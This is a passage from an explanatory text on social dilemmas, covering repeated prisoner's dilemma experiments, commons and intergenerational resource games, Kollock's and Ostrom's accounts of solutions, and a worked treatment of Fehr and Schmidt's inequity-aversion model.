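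The patience threshold is thus a better guide to where cooperation will fail than to where it will succeed. Even where cooperation could be an equilibrium, about half of experienced subjects began by defecting. One reason is that the threshold does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which few people cooperated, although it had the same threshold as the dollar game and a continuation probability of 0.75. The loss from cooperating alone was eight times the value of mutual cooperation, as if a student who gave to a selfish partner ended up with −7 dollars instead of nothing.

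To allow for this fear, suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the partner is playing grim trigger or will always keep. Grim trigger is then the better strategy in the dollar game if δ is at least 2/3, not 1/2. In general the condition is

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S) = 1 − K,

where K is Rapoport's cooperation index. So the index has a meaning in repeated games: the higher it is, the less patience a player needs who is unsure of the partner. Game theorists say that cooperation is risk dominant when this condition is met. In the seventh game, 56 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when it was met, and 16 per cent when it was not.

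One of the experiments had payoffs equivalent to those of the dollar game, with a continuation probability of 0.75. Researchers estimated from the subjects' choices that 30 per cent always defected, 40 per cent played tit-for-tat, 21 per cent played grim trigger, and 9 per cent defected first and then copied their partner. Nobody cooperated unconditionally. When greed and fear were twice as large relative to the value of cooperation, the share who always defected rose to 64 per cent. The basic threshold was then 2/3, still below the continuation probability, but the stricter threshold was 4/5, which is above it.

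As in Rapoport's experiments, patience and reciprocity could each explain these choices. The random ending also changes only the chance of being paid again, not how long people wait for their money. Dal Bó and Fréchette mention one experiment, by Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted, that also reduced the value of later payoffs. People cooperated more when later payoffs were discounted less, but the effect was not large.

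### Harm that carries over

In all these games, each round starts over, though players remember earlier rounds. Herr, Gardner and Walker's *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons* (1995) compared this with a commons in which the damage accumulates. Its game represented a groundwater basin, where pumping lowers the water level and makes further pumping more expensive. Two players ordered tokens for ten rounds, and each token ordered by either player raised the cost of the next by one cent. In one version, the cost returned to one cent at the start of every round. In the other, it carried over, so each order also made tokens more expensive in later rounds.

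If costs carry over, the two players earn the most together by each ordering 6 tokens per round. Selfish players would each order about 34 in the first round, 16 in the second and 8 in the third, and stop by the seventh, because each wants the cheap water before the other takes it. They would earn 76 per cent of the maximum, compared with 94 per cent if costs were reset each round.

This prediction doesn't depend on impatience, because a dollar in the tenth round is worth as much as a dollar in the first. A player who takes less now saves cheap water for both players, and the other player can take it. As in the fishery, even people who care about the later harm face this problem, because they bear only part of the harm.

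Average earnings were close to the prediction for selfish players when costs carried over. When costs were reset, earnings were well below the prediction, though they improved with experience. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a race, but it does not show how much worse delay made people behave. Only six people played each two-person version, so the comparison is also rather unreliable.

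Marco Janssen, Robert Holahan, Allen Lee and Elinor Ostrom made the race more realistic in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010). Groups collected tokens in real time from a shared computer screen. New tokens appeared faster where more of the old ones remained. Without communication, groups tended to collect most of the tokens quickly, leaving few to produce new ones.

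But collapse is not inevitable. *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons through Cooperation* (1997) used experimental markets in which two to five "firms" harvested a resource. The firms usually harvested less when they interacted repeatedly, and they showed little tendency to drive the resource to extinction, even when it was scarce at the start. Cooperation made it socially desirable to have more firms when one firm's harvesting affected the others within the same period, but not when the effects carried over to later periods.

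### Impatience or failure to see the link

Platt treated delay and ignorance as different causes of traps. A smoker may know about lung cancer and smoke anyway because the harm is delayed, while a man who shoots his friend because he "didn't know it was loaded" acts out of ignorance. In the fishery, either cause would lead to the same extra catch. Everyone still brings home 10 fish in seasons two and three, so a fisher who looks only at the catches will see nothing wrong until season four. Better information about the stock would help that fisher, but it would make no difference to one who knows what will happen and does not care.

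In a typical experiment described in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002), players fish for ten simulated seasons, and the experimenter can vary whether they learn the size of the stock, how fast it recovers and what the others have taken. Edney and Harper (1978), in *The Effects of Information in a Resource Management Problem*, explained to their subjects that harvesting points for short-term gain would destroy the shared pool and was self-defeating. Most groups still destroyed the pool, even when the experimenters gave them a harvesting strategy that would have preserved it.

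Mistrust is a plausible explanation of this result, because a player who holds back gains little if the others do not. Groups whose members could communicate generally did better, which fits this explanation, although discussion may also have helped people understand the task. Ignorance of the consequences is a poor explanation, and so is ordinary impatience, since few people would give up much of their reward to get points a few minutes sooner.

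People can know what to expect in the future and still fail to see what it implies for their choices now. Dal Bó and Fréchette report an experiment in which subjects estimated how long a randomly ending game would last. The average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds when the correct answers were 2 and 4. Yet subjects in these experiments hardly took the game's likely length into account when they first played. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 points in the fifteenth.

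The subjects had learned how partners respond. They had presumably not become more patient in an hour or two. A subject whose last partner had cooperated at the start was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game. But a fishing community cannot learn this way, because this kind of learning needs many quick repetitions and the community cannot go through fifteen collapses of its stock.

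### When the harm falls on later generations

Victims can retaliate only if they meet the defector again. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues removed that possibility with a game much like the fishery. Each "generation" of five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, it was gone for good. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

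A selfish player would take 20 units however likely the next generation was, because all the later benefits go to other people. Yet 68 per cent of players took 10 or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were refilled, and by the fourth generation none was left. One person who takes 20 can push an otherwise careful group over the limit, and if each player has a 68 per cent chance of taking 10 or fewer, all five do so only about 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵).

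The researchers then had each group vote on how much to take, and gave everyone the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Selfish people would have voted to empty the pool, so voting worked only because most people were not selfish. Voting also removed the risk of holding back while others took more, and the share of people who chose 10 or fewer rose to 88 per cent. It was much less effective when two of the five could ignore the result. So in the original game, many who took too much may have cared about the next generation but doubted that their own restraint would save anything.

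The generations in this experiment played one after another, and nobody had to wait long for a reward. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, introduced real delays. Groups had to contribute enough money to reach a collective target, or their members were likely to lose an additional endowment. Players received any money they held back immediately, but the reward for reaching the target would come the next day for some groups and after seven weeks for others. For the remaining groups, the reward money would go towards planting trees, which would mostly benefit other people over several decades.

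Seven of the ten groups with a one-day delay reached the target, but none of the 11 tree-planting groups did. If the two conditions were equivalent, all seven successes would fall among the one-day groups by chance only about one time in a thousand. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect, but comparing it with the one-day delay is a better test of impatience, because participants in both conditions would have received the reward themselves. The tree-planting groups faced a longer delay and also had to give up their own reward for the benefit of strangers, so it is unclear how much of their failure was due to impatience and how much to caring less about other people.

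## Kollock's three kinds of solution

Voting saved the shared pools in Hauser and colleagues' experiment because most players cared about the next generation and the median rule bound those who did not. In his 1998 review, Kollock treats these as separate solutions to a social dilemma. He sorts solutions by whether people are purely selfish and whether anyone can change the rules of the game.

| Kind of solution | Are people purely selfish? | Do the rules change? |
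|---|---|---|
| Motivational | No | No |
| Strategic | Yes | No |
| Structural | Possibly | Yes |

### Caring about other people's outcomes

Motivational solutions depend on people giving some weight to what others receive. Psychologists call a person's usual weighting a social value orientation. Cooperators try to maximise the total for everyone, individualists their own payoff, and competitors the gap between their own payoff and the other person's. A common test asks people to choose between three ways of sharing points with a stranger: 480 each, 540 for themselves and 280 for the stranger, or 480 for themselves and 80 for the stranger. The first option has the largest total, the second gives the chooser the most, and the third has the widest gap.

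According to interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed, people do not respond directly to the payoffs the experimenter shows them. As Van Lange and colleagues explain, they transform these into subjective payoffs that reflect their wider concerns, and choose on that basis. In the dollar game, the three orientations turn one set of payoffs into three different games:

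| Orientation | What counts | T | R | P | S | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Own payoff | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| Cooperator | Sum of both payoffs | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Give |
| Competitor | Own payoff minus the other's | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | Keep |

Two cooperators have no dilemma, because giving is now dominant for both. Two competitors have none either, because they value mutual giving no more than mutual keeping. A person can care less about the other student than a full cooperator does and still give. Giving costs a dollar and brings the other student two, so anyone who values the other's dollar more than half as much as their own will give.

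Orientation predicts behaviour only modestly. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found a correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation, which corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.39 when participants played for nothing and 0.23 when they played for money, so some people are probably less generous when real money is at stake.

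Even this correlation may not be entirely due to motives. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that orientation also predicts how much cooperation people expect from others. Cooperators may therefore give more partly because they expect others to cooperate more. In one experiment that Van Lange and colleagues describe, 70 per cent of participants were exactly as cooperative as they expected the other person to be.

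### Why talking helps

Kollock also discusses communication and group identity as motivational solutions. People who talk can state their intentions, make promises, appeal to each other's conscience and come to see themselves as a group. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, so the average person who could talk cooperated more than roughly 84 per cent of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had more than twice the effect of written messages. Communication also helped more in larger groups, where retaliation is least practical.

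Speech increases cooperation more than writing does, which suggests that the information exchanged is only part of the explanation. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, describe several experiments in which people could communicate only by announcing how much they intended to contribute. The announcements did not increase cooperation, and in one experiment they reduced it. Talking did not seem to be enough by itself either. Some of the groups in Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee's experiment spent their discussion estimating incomes in an American state, and they cooperated no more than groups that had not talked.

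Hoenow and Pourviseh suspected that forbidding people to discuss a game they already knew about might have spoiled the conversation. In their own experiment, with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, some groups talked about an unrelated topic before they had heard of the public goods game. These groups contributed more than silent groups, and groups that discussed the game contributed even more. Both kinds of conversation mainly helped people who were not already close, so talking seems to partly substitute for existing ties.

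Discussing the game also improved people's understanding of it, but this did not explain the higher contributions. Surprisingly, neither kind of conversation much changed what people expected others to contribute, so the villagers were apparently not just reassuring one another. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people felt obliged to keep their commitments, which fits earlier evidence that commitments are the most important part of discussion.

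Group identity can also do harm. Van Lange and colleagues give the example of soldiers who fight hard out of loyalty to their country. When soldiers on both sides do this, each side solves its own social dilemma, but the war between them becomes worse.

### Selfish people who influence each other

Strategic solutions assume that people care only about their own payoffs but can influence what others do later. Tit-for-tat is the best-known example. Another strategy is to leave an uncooperative partner instead of retaliating.

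Suppose that in a repeated dollar game, students who give will abandon any partner who keeps. An abandoned student spends k rounds alone, earning $1 in each, and then finds a new partner who gives. A student who exploits one partner after another earns an average of (3 + k)/(1 + k) dollars a round, while one who always gives to the same partner earns $2. Exploitation therefore earns more than giving if a new partner is available at once, the same after one round alone, and less after two or more. An exploiter may do worse than this in practice, because people who give tend to stay together and many of those looking for a partner will be exploiters too.

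It is less clear that letting people choose their groups raises cooperation in practice. *Group Formation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, a survey of 62 papers, found that cooperators are very sensitive to the presence of free riders. But studies in which people chose their own groups produced no more cooperation than studies in which the experimenters sorted them. Both methods may still produce more cooperation than random grouping. Expulsion is a stronger threat than departure, and Van Lange and colleagues report that even the possibility of expulsion increases cooperation.

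A group can also use a version of grim trigger, in which everybody stops contributing for good once anybody defects. Kollock reports that experimental subjects were reluctant to use such group-wide trigger strategies. This is understandable, because in the four-person public goods game, each of the three remaining contributors would lose 4 tokens a round by carrying out the threat.

Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, add that people who see only the results of others' choices may mistake bad luck for defection. In that case, suspending cooperation for a while is better than ending it permanently, but it is hard to decide for how long, because too mild a response invites abuse and too harsh a response wastes the benefits of cooperation.

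### Changing the rules

Structural solutions change the game itself, most directly by changing the payoffs so that defecting brings a smaller gain or cooperating a larger one. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, combined six decades of experiments involving 229,528 participants. Like Rapoport, they found more cooperation where the conflict of interests was smaller.

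Thresholds can also help if people agree on who should meet them. Suppose the 25 supporters in the earlier voting example choose which 13 of them will vote. If each of the 13 trusts the other 12 to turn up, none of them can stay home without defeating the proposal.

Making groups smaller is a less certain remedy. Olson's argument suggests that small groups should cooperate more, but Jin and colleagues found inconsistent evidence for an effect of group size. One difficulty is that changing the number of people also changes something else. If the public goods game grows from four players to 40 and the marginal return stays at 0.4, each token contributed is worth 16 to the group instead of 1.6. If the value to the group stays at 1.6, the marginal return falls to 0.04, and contributing costs the individual more. A larger group could plausibly cooperate more in the first case and less in the second.

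Another option for a commons is to limit who may use it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom showed that some communities had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without relying entirely on private ownership or government control. Many people had concluded from Hardin's pasture that a commons needed one or the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, farmers could send only as many cows to the communal summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Everyone could see how many cows a neighbour had, and nobody could buy extra animals just for the summer.

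Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements with ones that had failed and identified eight features that the successful ones tended to share, which she called design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in keeping with what they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
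4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes cheaply and locally.
7. Outside authorities respect the community's right to make its own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller units nested within bigger ones.

These principles come from case studies, which do not prove that adopting the same rules would rescue a failing commons. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to set up such rules and to preserve its pasture. Experiments do support some elements of the principles, however. Of the structural features that Jin and colleagues examined, sanctions and communication increased cooperation most.

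The small initial penalties are more puzzling, because weak sanctions reduced cooperation in several studies that Van Lange and colleagues cite. Perhaps people began to treat an ethical decision as a business one and saw the fine as a price. Ostrom's communities may have avoided this because a first fine was also a warning that the neighbours were watching and that the next fine would be larger.

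### Who pays for sanctions

Sanctions create a second dilemma, because each member would rather let the others pay for them. In the four-person public goods game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, so a fine of 13 would make contributing worthwhile. Suppose the group can hire an inspector for 6 tokens to impose this fine, and asks each member for 2, so that any three payments are enough. With an inspector, everyone contributes and earns 32 tokens. A member who helped pay for the inspector is left with 30, while a member who let the other three pay keeps all 32. If nobody pays, there is no inspector, and everyone keeps their tokens and earns only 20.

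This is the second-order dilemma. Sanctions against free riders are a public good, so people can free ride on them too. Appealing to the state does not remove the problem because people benefit from enforcement whether or not they helped to provide it, as Raub and colleagues point out. But the temptation to free ride on sanctions may be much smaller than in the original game. In the example, it is 2 tokens rather than 12.

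The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi investigated who would pay for sanctions. He started from Pruitt and Kimmel's argument that people cooperate when they want mutual cooperation and expect it from others. Yamagishi reasoned that people who want it but do not expect it have a reason to support sanctions. He gave Japanese students a questionnaire about how much they trusted other people, then had them play in groups of four. They could give money to the other members, and the experimenter doubled whatever they gave. In some groups, they could also pay into a fund for fining whoever gave least. The distrustful students gave less to one another when there were no sanctions, but they were more willing to pay into the fund.

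Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 American groups and got the same main results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more without sanctions. By the same reasoning, they should have paid less towards sanctions, but they did not. Trust therefore predicted differences in payment within a group better than differences between societies.

Later experiments have confirmed that many people will pay to punish free riders. Researchers have also let participants choose the rules before they play, and *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews 20 years of this work. Such experiments blur Kollock's distinction between playing a game and changing it, because choosing the rules becomes another move. In an example from Raub and colleagues, a seller who offers a guarantee changes the payoffs for strategic reasons.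 Communication is just as hard to classify. Kollock treats it as motivational because it affects what people care about, while Jin and colleagues treat it as structural because someone has to allow it. The three categories are therefore more useful for distinguishing explanations of cooperation than for classifying practical remedies.

### The wrong game?

Kollock thought that researchers had relied too heavily on the prisoner's dilemma and that many real dilemmas are better described as Assurance games. If so, reassuring people that their partners will cooperate matters more than fining those who don't.

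The evidence suggests that this is true of many people but not all. When Rapoport's subjects faced a program that always cooperated, they had little to fear, yet about half of them exploited it throughout. The three usual orientations also cannot explain the other half's behaviour as an Assurance game, because none of them would lead someone to give only if their partner did. In the table above, a cooperator gives even to a partner who keeps, while an individualist and a competitor never give.

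A preference for equality could produce that pattern. The usual test of orientation cannot distinguish it from a preference for the largest total, because the option of 480 points each has both the largest total and equal shares. Eek and Gärling (2006), in *Prosocials prefer equal outcomes to maximizing joint outcomes*, separated the two by adding an option with a larger total but unequal shares. People the test classes as cooperators, or "prosocials", preferred equal shares, even in a second study where the unequal option gave both people more. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated when they expected the other person to cooperate and defected when they expected defection.

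The three studies had only 157 participants, all students. The preference for equal outcomes may also not be unique to cooperators. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, found that individualists also demand equal outcomes when people's payoffs depend on each other. Most people may apply a norm of equality in such situations, whatever their orientation.

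Kollock mentions the wish to minimise differences between one's own and others' outcomes only in a footnote. A student in the dollar game with only this motive would match whatever the partner did, but would be just as happy if both kept their money as if both gave it. Someone who prefers mutual giving must also care about money. If the partner gives, such a student earns one dollar more by keeping than by giving, but ends up three dollars ahead of the partner. Their choice depends on how strongly they dislike being ahead, and Kollock's review contains no model for working out how strong that dislike must be for them to give.

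## How disliking inequality changes a two-person dilemma

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) presents a model in which people care about their own money but also dislike having less than others and, to the same or a smaller degree, having more. As in standard game theory, everyone chooses whatever brings them the most utility, given what they expect others to do. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that people differ in how much they dislike inequality, and that some are entirely selfish.

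### The utility function

If two people, i and j, receive xᵢ and xⱼ, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The first term is i's own payoff, the second is the loss from being behind, and the third is the loss from being ahead. Each "max" equals the gap if it is positive and zero otherwise, so only one loss can apply at a time. Each dollar by which i is behind lowers i's utility by α, and each dollar by which i is ahead lowers it by β. Economists call α disadvantageous inequity aversion and β advantageous inequity aversion, or loosely envy and guilt. A selfish person has α = β = 0.

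Fehr and Schmidt assume that β ≤ α and that 0 ≤ β < 1. The first assumption means that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. It rests partly on an experiment by George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman, who asked people to rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received. The subjects strongly disliked getting less than the other person. Many also disliked getting more, but less strongly.

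Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person, because giving it away costs a dollar but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a β of 1, the same person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead by a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt consider this very implausible, so β should be below 1.

A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead, like the competitors in tests of social value orientation. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games in their paper. In the dollar game, for instance, a competitor always keeps, just as a selfish person does.

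α has no upper limit. Someone who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the other person's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. At that minimum, the gap narrows by only 1/α dollars because their own payoff also falls by a dollar. The narrower gap is worth one unit of utility, which offsets the dollar spent. A person with an α of 1 will pay a dollar to reduce the other person's payoff by $2, and a person with an α of 4 will pay a dollar to reduce it by only $1.25.

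With n people, i compares their own payoff with each of the others' and takes the average:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where each sum covers everyone except i. In the four-person public goods game described earlier, a lone free rider gets 44 tokens and the three contributors get 24 each. The free rider is 20 tokens ahead of all three, so the average lead is 20 and the utility is 44 − 20β. A contributor is 20 behind one person and level with two, so the utility is 24 − (20/3)α. Without the division by n − 1, a free rider who was 20 tokens ahead of everyone would feel 13 times as guilty in a group of forty as in a group of four. Inequality would then outweigh money simply because the group was large.

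The contributor in this example does not care that the free rider also earns more than the other two contributors. Fehr and Schmidt call this kind of inequity aversion "self-centered" because people mind only the gaps between their own payoffs and those of others.

### The dollar game in utilities

In the dollar game, the payoffs are equal if both students give or both keep. If only one gives, the gap is three dollars. The game therefore becomes:

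| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 2 | −3α |
| **Keep** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, work through a game with these payoffs. If the other student gives, giving is at least as good as keeping when 2 ≥ 3 − 3β, that is, when β is at least 1/3. Keeping earns a student one more dollar but puts them three dollars ahead, so for giving to be at least as good, each dollar of the lead must reduce their utility by at least a third of a unit. If the other student keeps, keeping is always better, because giving leaves the student with less money and creates more inequality.

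Here is the game for four kinds of student, with greed and fear measured in utility:

| Student | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Reply to giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Keep |
| α = 1, β = 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.4 | 4 | Keep |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −0.8 | 4 | Give |
| α = 4, β = 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | −12 | −0.8 | 13 | Give |

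Guilt reduces greed from 1 to 1 − 3β, while envy increases fear from 1 to 1 + 3α. Since α is at least as large as β, inequity aversion increases fear by at least as much as it reduces greed.

When two students both have a β of 0.6, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an Assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both give and another in which both keep. If either student has a β below 1/3, that student always keeps, the other keeps in response, and mutual keeping is the only equilibrium. In a population where 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest are below 1/3, only 16 per cent of random pairs could sustain mutual giving, even if everyone knew everyone else's preferences.

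The same reasoning works for any prisoner's dilemma. A person answers cooperation with cooperation if

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S),

which is greed, measured in money, divided by the gap that defection would create. For Rapoport's game I the threshold is 0.05, for games IV and XI it is 0.25, for games II, III and XII it is 0.45, and for game V it is 0.49. Games II, III and XII have the same threshold although their cooperation indices range from 0.1 to 0.5, because they differ only in the payoff for mutual defection, which is irrelevant to someone whose partner is cooperating.

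All of these thresholds are below one half because 2R is greater than T + S in all of Rapoport's games. Whenever that condition holds, T − R is less than half of T − S. A person with a β of 0.5, who would be barely willing to hand over a dollar when ahead, would therefore answer cooperation with cooperation in any such game.

### How sure a student must be of the partner

A student who chooses at the same time as the partner has to guess. Let p be the probability that the partner gives. Giving is at least as good as keeping if

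2p − 3α(1 − p) ≥ (3 − 3β)p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to

p ≥ (1 + 3α)/(3(α + β)).

With a β of 0.6, p must be at least 0.83 if α is 1, and at least 0.94 if α is 4. For a student with an α of 1, giving is better than keeping by 0.8 units if the partner gives, but worse by 4 units if the partner keeps, so the partner must be at least five times as likely to give as to keep. Envy discourages cooperation here because it makes being exploited more painful without making mutual giving more attractive.

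The assumption that α is at least as large as β rules out low thresholds. For a given β, the threshold is lowest when α equals β, and in the dollar game this minimum is always above two thirds. In any other symmetric prisoner's dilemma it is above one half, because such a person always loses more utility by being exploited than they gain by matching a cooperative partner.

Fehr and Schmidt's model does not easily explain cooperation between strangers who meet once. In Gächter and colleagues' one-shot experiments, fewer than half of the students cooperated in any game, so someone with the preferences in the model who knew this should always have defected. Those who cooperated must have been too optimistic about their partners or have had some other motive. Optimism is a reasonable explanation, since people who cooperate tend to expect more cooperation from others, but then beliefs are as important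 to explaining cooperation as the dislike of inequality.

Rapoport thought that prisoners could escape their dilemma only if they were trustworthy and also trusted each other. In the dollar game, trustworthiness requires a β of at least 1/3, and trust requires a high enough p. A student can have one without the other. Two students with a β of 0.6 who each put the chance of the other giving at 70 per cent will both keep, although each would give if certain that the other would.

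If beliefs matter this much, anything that changes them should also affect cooperation. In an experiment by Lee Ross and Andrew Ward, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters called it the "community game" than when they called it the "Wall Street game". In their 2006 survey, Fehr and Schmidt argue that this need not be irrational, because the friendlier name may have led people to expect more cooperation. They explain the effect of communication the same way. Talking can help two inequity-averse students settle on the better equilibrium, but selfish students have no reason to keep a promise to give.

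The explanation fits only some of the evidence on communication. In Hoenow and Pourviseh's experiment, Namibian villagers contributed more after talking, without expecting much more from one another. If dislike of inequality alone explained the increase, talking should have worked by raising their expectations.

### When one student moves first

Much of the difficulty disappears if one student chooses first and the other sees the choice. Suppose the second student has a β of at least 1/3. If the first student gives, the second values giving at 2 and keeping at 3 − 3β, which is no more than 2, and so gives. If the first student keeps, the second keeps too. The first student therefore gets 2 dollars by giving and 1 dollar by keeping, and will give even if completely selfish.

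| Whose β is at least 1/3? | Both choose at once | The first student's choice is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Both students | Both give, or both keep | Both give |
| Only the second student | Both keep | Both give |
| Only the first student | Both keep | Both keep |
| Neither student | Both keep | Both keep |

Only the second student's guilt matters in the sequential game. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) points out that this lets pairs cooperate even if they could not sustain cooperation when choosing simultaneously. Mutual keeping is also no longer an equilibrium outcome for two averse students, because the first can now bring about mutual giving by giving first.

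The table assumes that the students know each other's preferences. If the first student is unsure, let q be the probability that the second will return a gift. A selfish student will give if 2q is at least 1, so q must be at least one half. A first student who dislikes being behind needs

q ≥ (1 + 3α)/(2 + 3α),

which is 0.8 for an α of 1 and 0.93 for an α of 4. Selfish people should therefore be easier to persuade to go first than envious ones. Even so, if only 40 per cent of partners would return the gift, giving would bring a selfish student 80 cents on average, less than the dollar from keeping. If each gift tripled in value instead of doubling, the same 40 per cent would be enough, because giving would bring $1.20.

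Fehr and Schmidt cite two experimental studies of sequential dilemmas, by Watabe and colleagues and by Hayashi and colleagues. In both, first movers cooperated much more often than people who had to choose simultaneously. Second movers very often returned cooperation, and almost never cooperated with someone who had defected. The model predicts this pattern, and the second movers' cooperation is particularly good evidence against pure selfishness, since they had nothing left to gain by cooperating.

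Raising the temptation T while leaving the other payoffs alone raises the threshold (T − R)/(T − S), so fewer second movers should return cooperation. Consistent with this, Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton found, according to Duffy and Muñoz-García, that second movers returned cooperation more often when the temptation was smaller. But people who simply want to repay a kindness would also do this if they were less willing to repay it when it costs more.

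Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a more direct test by making the payoffs from mutual cooperation unequal. In their basic games, a lone defector received 7 dollars and a lone cooperator 1. In one game, mutual cooperation paid each player 4 dollars, while in another it paid one player 4 and the other 6. Participants played every game both simultaneously and sequentially, and did not learn the results until the end.

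Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, when both players get 4 from mutual cooperation, each will cooperate if the other does, provided their own β is at least 0.5. In the unequal game, the player who gets 4 is behind even when both cooperate, and needs a β of at least 0.75. The player who gets 6 gains almost as much from cooperating as from defecting, and needs a β of only 0.25.

When the players chose simultaneously, those who could get 4 in either game cooperated significantly less in the unequal one. Someone who cared about the total, or about whoever was worst off, would not have cooperated less just because the partner could get an extra 2 dollars. The favoured players cooperated at about the same rate in both games, 36 per cent compared with 34.7, perhaps because they expected less cooperation from their partners. When the favoured players moved second and knew that their partner had cooperated,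 they cooperated significantly more often in the unequal game, as predicted.

The evidence for envy is weaker than it looks, though. When the less favoured players moved second, their cooperation was only slightly lower in the unequal game, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the larger difference in simultaneous play may therefore have come from doubts about the partner rather than a dislike of ending up behind.

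### Patience and inequity aversion

Two selfish students in a repeated dollar game can sustain giving through the threat of permanent retaliation if their discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Guilt lowers this threshold, because it reduces the one-time payoff from keeping from 3 to 3 − 3β. Giving is then at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 − 3β + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (1 − 3β)/(2 − 3β).

| β | Smallest δ that sustains giving |
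|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 or more | 0 |

A β of 0.2 is too small to make a student give in a single round, but it noticeably reduces the patience needed in a long series. For this reason, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, describe fairness as a "substitute" for time discounting. Two students with a δ of 0.4 could not sustain cooperation if they were selfish, but could if both had a β of 0.2. An observer who saw them cooperate and assumed they were selfish would overestimate their patience.

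However, both students must meet the condition. If one has a β of 0.2 and the other is selfish, the selfish one still needs a δ of at least 1/2, despite the partner's guilt.

The calculation also assumes that students compare what they earn in each round separately. If they compare running totals instead, a student who defects once will still be three dollars ahead in every later round, and will feel guilty each time. The threshold would then be (1 − 3β)/2, or 0.2 instead of 0.29 when β is 0.2. Fehr and Schmidt's model was for games played once, so it does not specify whether people compare single rounds or running totals.

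Envy has no effect on this threshold, because a student who defects against a cooperative partner is never behind. It does matter to a student who is unsure of the partner. Suppose, as before, that the partner is equally likely to retaliate permanently after a defection or to keep from the start. Starting by giving is then the better strategy if

δ ≥ 1 − K/(1 + α − β),

where K is Rapoport's cooperation index, 1/3 in the dollar game. A selfish student needs a δ of 2/3, and so does one whose α and β are equal. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, the student needs a δ of 0.81. As α is never smaller than β, inequity aversion cannot lower this stricter threshold and will usually raise it.

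Fairness can therefore replace patience in making cooperation possible, but not in making a cautious person willing to try it. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette combined, the stricter threshold, which is the one for a cautious person to try cooperating, predicted people's behavior better. So we can't infer that a fair-minded population needs little patience to cooperate.

The direct evidence is mixed. Dreber and colleagues calculated which strategies would suit someone with an α of 2 and a β of 0.6 in their repeated game with mistakes. When the benefit of cooperating was smallest, such a person would always defect, as a selfish person would, so these preferences could not explain why some subjects cooperated. When the benefit was larger, they would do best with a suspicious strategy that hardly anyone used. The lenient strategies that many subjects used successfully also had low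 utility in the model, because a lenient player earns less than the other player while waiting through several defections. The researchers tried only one pair of values, but a higher α would make leniency even less appealing.

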